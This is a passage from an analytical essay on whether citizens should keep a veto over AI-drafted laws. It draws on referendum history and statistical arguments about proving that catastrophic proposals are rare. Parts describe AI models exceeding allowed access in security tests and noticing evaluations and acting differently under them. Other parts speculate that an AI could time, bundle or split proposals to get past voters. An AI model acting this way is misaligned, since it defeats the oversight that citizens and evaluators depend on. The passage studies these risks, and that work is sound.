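The gap between the two rates is still informative. Elkins and Hudson suspect that a full constitution is so long and broad that many voters form no real opinion and just vote yes. A harmful clause that would fail on its own could then pass inside a longer text. If an AI drafted policy in large packages, this would raise s even if the AI made no attempt to deceive.

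Turkey's 2010 referendum shows how voters can mistake a transfer of power for a liberal reform. According to Collin (2019), in *Populist and authoritarian referendums*, most observers thought the constitutional amendments, which included changes to the judiciary, were liberal and would bring the country closer to European standards. Many voters' attitude was "yes, but not enough". The amendments passed with 57.9% of the vote, and the European Union welcomed the result. A minority warned that the judicial changes would let the ruling party consolidate its power. Over the next seven years, President Erdoğan and his party changed the election rules and attacked the press and universities, and in 2017 voters approved a presidential system by 51.4%.

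The purpose of Turkey's constitutional changes was much clearer by 2017. Turnout in the country's three referendums on them rose from 67.5% in 2007 to 85.4% in 2017, while the yes vote fell from 69% to 51.4%. This fits the idea that people look harder at a proposal when its danger is obvious. But the 2017 proposal still passed, amid complaints of irregularities. By then, earlier changes had weakened the press and the courts, which might otherwise have warned voters or protected the count.

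In February 2016, Bolivians rejected a more open proposal, which would have let President Evo Morales run for a fourth term. The yes vote was 49%. The following year the country's high court ruled that term limits could not apply to him, and he ran in 2019. He lost office that year after protests. Citizens had recognised the proposal and vetoed it, but their veto did not bind Morales.

Welp and Whitehead, in *Referendums about Presidential Mandates*, list every proposed or actual popular vote on presidential terms in Latin America between 1990 and 2022. In nine cases the aim was to allow re-election:

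| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Approved | Peru 1993, Ecuador 1994, Venezuela 2009 |
| Rejected | Panama 1998, Venezuela 2007, Bolivia 2016 |
| Cancelled before the vote | Argentina 1993, Colombia 2009, Honduras 2009 |

Voters rejected three of the six proposals they voted on. With so few cases, the true rejection rate could be from about 12% to 88%, which includes both the 70% and the 25% in the first table. Only Panama's rejection lasted. In Venezuela, President Hugo Chávez lost in 2007 but tried again in 2009 and won with 54.86%. The 2009 question, which *Report on Term-Limits Part I* quotes, described the change as one that "widens the political rights of people" by letting any elected official stand again. If only lasting rejections count, D is one in six in this sample.

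### What the voting record leaves out

Leaders often choose whether to hold a vote, and they avoid votes that they expect to lose. In 68 cases, a country adopted a new constitution although its existing one required referendums for amendments. Elkins and Hudson found that leaders held a referendum in only half of these cases. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) reports that some presidents instead relied on judges to interpret term limits away. If the attempts that would have lost never reach the ballot, the record makes voters look more gullible than they are. *Report on Term-Limits Part I* calls referendums on abolishing term limits "particularly dangerous" because the incumbent usually calls them.

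But leaders sometimes misjudge the public. Of 11 new constitutions that voters rejected, Elkins and Hudson count four that an ambitious or autocratic government had chosen to put to a vote, including Uruguay's in 1980 and Zimbabwe's in 2000. Uruguay's military regime carried out some of the changes anyway.

Manipulated counts also make voters look less watchful. In official results, Africans rejected 6 of 129 constitutional proposals and Asians 2 of 124. Elkins and Hudson doubt many of the lopsided results, particularly from countries such as Azerbaijan, and find that amendments fail more often in more democratic countries. In 2024, Qatar's rulers reported that 90.6% of voters approved abolishing legislative elections, a few weeks after the emir announced the vote. Such a result is very weak evidence of what citizens would do with a secret ballot, a free press and time to think.

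Another bias makes voters look better at recognising catastrophic proposals than they are. Researchers can easily list votes on term limits because the proposal itself shows who gains, so the list contains few proposals that hide it. Most lists would class Turkey's 2010 vote as a judicial reform. The Latin American record therefore tests voters mainly on the more visible catastrophes, and even there their vetoes often failed to last.

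A citizen veto on AI proposals would avoid some of these problems if every proposal went to a vote, officials counted the votes honestly and a rejection was binding. But if the AI learned which proposals pass and when, it could choose and time its proposals to win. Welp and Whitehead also cite research showing that popular presidents usually succeed in extending their terms, which suggests that many voters judge the proposer more than the proposal. An AI whose last 500 laws had worked well would be very popular, and voters' trust in it would help its one catastrophic proposal pass.

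A dangerous change can also be split into several laws that each look like good policy. If it needs five such laws, citizens with the running example's error rates would approve all five 33% of the time, about as often as they would approve the whole change at once if it looked like an ordinary bad proposal (30%). If each rejected proposal could return for one more vote, all five would pass 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the whole change. Elkins and Hudson advise citizens who want an effective veto to vote on separate, specific changes at long intervals. Separate votes prevent bundling but make it easier to split up a dangerous change.

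## Whether AI proposals can be shown safe enough to drop the veto

The veto could be worth keeping even if citizens would miss most catastrophic proposals, as long as such proposals are common enough. A government that wanted to drop it would have to show that its AI almost never makes them. If the AI is very accurate and citizens have the running example's error rates, that means fewer than about one in 35,000 proposals.

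### Average accuracy and worst cases

Suppose one AI drafts good proposals 95% of the time and never drafts a catastrophic one. Another drafts good proposals 99.5% of the time, but one in 5,000 of its proposals is catastrophic. Citizens who adopted every proposal would gain 0.85 units per proposal from the first AI and lose about 1 unit per proposal from the second. A test that scored 1,000 proposals from each for accuracy would almost certainly rank the second AI higher, and it would have only an 18% chance of including a catastrophic proposal.

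An AI model's average behaviour can also improve while the danger of a catastrophe rises. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, meaning the one that behaved most nearly as intended. Anthropic also thought that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of the document published with the model. Misbehaviour had become rarer, but a more capable model could do more damage when it did misbehave.

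### How good AI policy advice is

Nobody has measured q for AI policy proposals. Measuring it would require adopting many of them and waiting for the results. The nearest evidence comes from tests of how well AI predicts a policy's effects.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the plans that economists had filed before running their studies and asked how large each effect would be. The models had no internet access, and Vivalt used only results that became public after the models' training data ended. The sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, of which the newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was eligible for 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect in the other papers. The models' stated uncertainty was also about right. For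 five of the six models, between 75% and 83% of the true results fell inside the range the model gave as 80% likely.

For ordinary proposals, these results suggest that q could be high. They are much weaker evidence about e:

- Astra's mean error, 0.098, was nearly twice its median. A few papers account for much of the models' error, and rare large errors are the ones that matter for e.
- Few of the policies and programmes did harm, so the sample hardly tests whether an AI can foresee harm.
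- Nearly all the studies were randomised trials, and economists don't run trials of policies that could ruin a country.
- The economists chose in advance which outcomes to measure, whereas a disguised catastrophe may work through an outcome that nobody thought to measure.

AI has also caught up with the best human forecasters on questions about world events. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), the models fell short of top forecasters on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. In the second quarter of 2025, the best team of AI bots on Metaculus trailed a team of professionals by 20 points per question. By summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, which chance could easily explain (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). An AI has since won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now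 beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026).

A policy proposal depends on a harder kind of forecast, about what will happen if the government adopts it and what will happen if it doesn't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional forecasts as a remaining challenge. They are hard to score because only one of the two futures happens.

Tests of AI on policy itself are narrower. Koshy and Mordue (2025), in *Strengthening democracy*, had a small, older model read the parliamentary debates on three Canadian bills and recommend policies, which they then compared with the bills. The recommendations sometimes matched the law and sometimes raised points the law left out, but the comparison can't show which would have worked better. *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?* (2026) adapts a model to predict whether workers without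 standard jobs in China will join a pension scheme. In a blind comparison, experts rated its reasoning above the other models' reasoning. Using it in another country would mean rebuilding its policy inputs and collecting new data to check it.

### The rule of three

If each of N proposals independently has a chance e of being catastrophic, the chance that none is catastrophic is (1 − e)^N. For small e, this is close to exp(−e·N), which falls to 5% when e·N reaches about 3. So after N proposals without a catastrophe, people can be 95% confident that e is below about 3/N, a result called the rule of three.

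Showing that e is below one in 35,000 therefore takes about 105,000 proposals without a catastrophe. Going by the Swiss referendum figures, parliament has passed roughly 3,500 measures open to challenge since 1874, or about 23 a year. At that pace the test would take about 4,600 years.

The number of clean proposals needed depends on the stakes and on how good the veto is. At very high accuracy it is roughly:

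N = 3·D·C / (r·B)

The table keeps r at 20% and B at 1.

| Catastrophes citizens would stop (D) | Loss from a catastrophe (C) | Clean proposals needed | Years at 23 a year | Years at 200 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10,000 | 105,000 | 4,600 | 525 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 7,500 | 330 | 38 |
| 70% | 100 | 1,050 | 46 | 5 |

A veto that hardly works is easier to drop because citizens would lose less protection. The last row helps the critics most. If no proposal of a certain kind could cause a loss of more than 100 units, a fast AI could qualify to skip the veto on that kind within a few years.

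A government doesn't strictly need 95% confidence, because V depends on the average value of e, not its upper limit. If the government started by treating every value of e from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after N clean proposals it would expect e to be about 1/N, so 35,000 clean proposals would be enough. A government with good reasons to think catastrophes are rare would need fewer, but its decision would then rest mainly on those reasons rather than on the record.

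The veto hides some of the evidence about how often proposals are catastrophic. If citizens reject 70% of catastrophic proposals, only 30% take effect and reveal the harm. Unless experts can recognise the others afterwards, it would take 350,000 proposals with no observed catastrophe to establish what 105,000 would establish without a veto. But without a veto, every catastrophic proposal in the test would take effect. If e were exactly one in 35,000, a run of 105,000 proposals would contain three catastrophes on average, at a loss of 30,000 units.

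### Failures that come in clusters

The rule of three also assumes that proposals are independent, but a single flaw in a model can affect many of its proposals. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, after the same kind of setup error. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found no other case as serious.

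Four cases in 481 million is a rate of one in 120 million. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests where the models might have had internet access, and it found three cases, or one in 47,000. The second rate is more than 2,000 times the first, and neither predicts what would happen in the next faulty test. Citizens would learn just as little about the AI's first proposal on engineered viruses from a record of 100,000 clean proposals on parking, licences and school timetables.

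Anthropic's first search missed the fourth case, which dated from January 2026 and was found only in August. A clean record is only as reliable as the search behind it, and laws are harder to check than transcripts because a fatal flaw in a law may have no effect for decades.

Even careful policy studies have few independent cases. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) tests how well AI models and twelve people predict changes in activity on the crowdsourced fact-checking system of Weibo, a Chinese social network, after policy events there. Its 40 questions cover only five events, so the test is closer to five observations than to 40.

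Each new model restarts the count, at least partly. Anthropic published safety assessments for Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, and released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Suppose that some new models have a flaw that makes one in 1,000 of their proposals catastrophic, and that the rest never propose a catastrophe. To keep e below one in 35,000 over the long run, fewer than one model in 35 can have the flaw. By the rule of three, showing this takes 105 models in a row without a sign of the flaw, and each must draft about 3,000 proposals before the flaw would probably have appeared. With a new model every ten weeks, that would take about 20 years.

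A government could avoid restarting the count by keeping one model for decades, but it would give up every later improvement, and the world would become less like the one in which the model earned its record.

### Behaviour under test

Tests are a poor substitute for a record of adopted proposals if the AI behaves differently when it is tested. They are attractive because an AI can draft 105,000 test proposals far faster than any country can adopt that many real ones.

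The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, and that several properties that help people monitor them are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. In 96% of cases in AISI's tests, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

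Noticing a test does no harm if the model would have acted the same way anyway. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found signs inside the model that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from Mythos 5.2's behavioural audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

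In the worst case, a model would recognise 96% of tests and always behave well when it did. Only about 4,200 of 105,000 clean test proposals would then count as evidence. They would show that e is below one in 1,400, which is nowhere near enough to justify dropping the veto. There is no evidence that any model behaves like this when it drafts policy, and the AISI and Anthropic results come from quite different tasks.

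Laws that have taken effect are better evidence than tests. But a model might still treat a routine licensing rule differently from a law on emergency powers, and nearly all of the record would be routine rules.

### Errors in the risk estimate itself

Without a long enough record, the claim that e is tiny has to rest on an argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes this kind of argument about Anthropic's own models. It bases its rating on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The second claim rests partly on experience with earlier models. The report lists limitations, including sudden changes as models grow and the possibility that models notice tests more often than Anthropic believes. The rating concerns models that act against their developers' intentions in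 high-stakes settings. It doesn't cover an honest mistake in a draft law, so a government would need a separate argument for that.

Anthropic's risk rating has already risen once. In April 2026, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) put the risk from Mythos Preview at "very low". By September, its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 put the risk of catastrophic harm at "low". Security-test incidents had made the company less certain of its argument, though nobody had measured a rise in the rate of catastrophes. Anthropic kept the "low" rating for Opus 5.5 and then for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the latest rating but describes the company's judgements about risk categories as "ultimately a function of vibes".

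Such doubts matter most when the estimated risk is very small, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain. An expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe is really giving the probability on the assumption that the calculation is right. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of a catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to particle physics. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano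 described the odds of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider as below 10⁻⁴⁰, but the chance of an error in the reasoning must be far larger than that.

Suppose a developer argues that only one proposal in a million is catastrophic, and that the true rate is one in 1,000 if the argument is wrong. If the argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, e averages about one in 91,000 and the veto isn't worth keeping. If the chance is 5%, e averages about one in 20,000 and the veto is worth keeping. The threshold above which the veto is worth keeping is about a 2.8% chance of error. Even if a better calculation lowered the developer's estimate to one in a billion, the threshold would rise only to 2.9%.

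Reasonable people could dispute whether such an argument is more than 97% reliable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if every paper received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get, and they treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws. They also cite a sample from two leading journals in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, though most were rounding or copying mistakes.

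A second, independent argument helps a great deal. If each argument has a 5% chance of being wrong, both are wrong only one time in 400, and e in the example falls to about one in 290,000. But two arguments that rely on the same tests, or on models from the same company, could easily be wrong for the same reason.

How strongly this reasoning supports a precaution also depends on how much harm would follow if the safety argument were wrong. Critics of the veto can object that no argument is certain, so the reasoning would keep every precaution forever. But it gives little reason to keep a veto over parking fees, where a mistaken safety case would do little harm. The reasoning also applies to claims made for the veto, such as the claim that citizens will seldom reject a proposal that would have averted a disaster.

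### What the veto adds to other safeguards

Expert review, courts, trials and staged adoption can also stop a catastrophic proposal or limit the damage, and critics can reasonably argue that some of them would do so more cheaply than a mass vote. The veto should then get credit only for the catastrophes that the others miss. If the other safeguards stop a share g of catastrophic proposals, the value that the veto adds is approximately:

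e·(1 − g)·D·C − r·B

D is now the share that citizens would catch of what remains.

Suppose one proposal in 10,000 is catastrophic, and a panel of experts would stop half of these while wrongly rejecting 2% of good proposals. Ignoring ordinary bad proposals, the panel alone is worth 0.48 units per proposal and the veto alone is worth 0.50. If citizens vote after the panel and still catch 70% of the remaining catastrophes, the veto adds only 0.15. If they catch less than 40%, which is more likely once experts have removed the obvious cases, the veto does more harm than good.

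Other safeguards also make it easier to justify dropping the veto. If they stopped 90% of catastrophic proposals and citizens caught a quarter of the rest, the veto would be worth keeping only if more than one draft in 1,250 were catastrophic. Ruling that out takes 3,750 clean drafts instead of 105,000, or about 19 years at 200 drafts a year. Several governments that used the same AI could get there sooner by pooling their records, but any flaw in the AI would affect all of them.

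Measuring a safeguard is far easier than measuring e, because testers can plant catastrophic proposals and count how many it catches. By the rule of three, a panel that catches 30 planted proposals in a row probably catches at least 90% of similar ones. But testers can plant only the kinds of disaster they have imagined. A panel should also record every real catastrophic draft it stops, which would show how often the AI produces such drafts before any of them causes a catastrophe.

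Trials and staged adoption lower C instead of e. Suppose a law begins in districts with 5% of the population, and the trial reveals four in five catastrophic flaws before the law goes national. The average loss from a catastrophic proposal then falls from 10,000 units to 2,400, and the veto is worth keeping only if more than one proposal in 8,400 is catastrophic. If the wait reduces the value of each good proposal by 5%, the loss from trials is a quarter of the loss from the veto. AI forecasts could help choose what to test. Vivalt finds that the models give wider ranges for effects that prove harder to predict, so a government could reserve trials for proposals with wide ranges.

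Some dangers, such as a released pathogen, don't stay inside a trial district. A law that weakens the courts may seem harmless until someone uses it. Courts usually act after a law has taken effect, which is too late if the loss is irreversible.

The case for relying on other safeguards also assumes that they fail independently. Three safeguards that each stop 80% of catastrophic proposals would together miss one in 125 if their mistakes were unrelated, but one in five if they all missed the same proposals. Experts, judges and trial designers may all consult the AI that wrote the proposal, and one government may appoint all of them, as Turkey's ruling party could once it controlled the courts.

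A government can fill an expert panel with its own people more easily than it can fill an electorate, and some voters know things that no panel does. If voters' warnings spread before polling day, the veto is worth more as an addition to expert review than you would expect from its detection rate alone.
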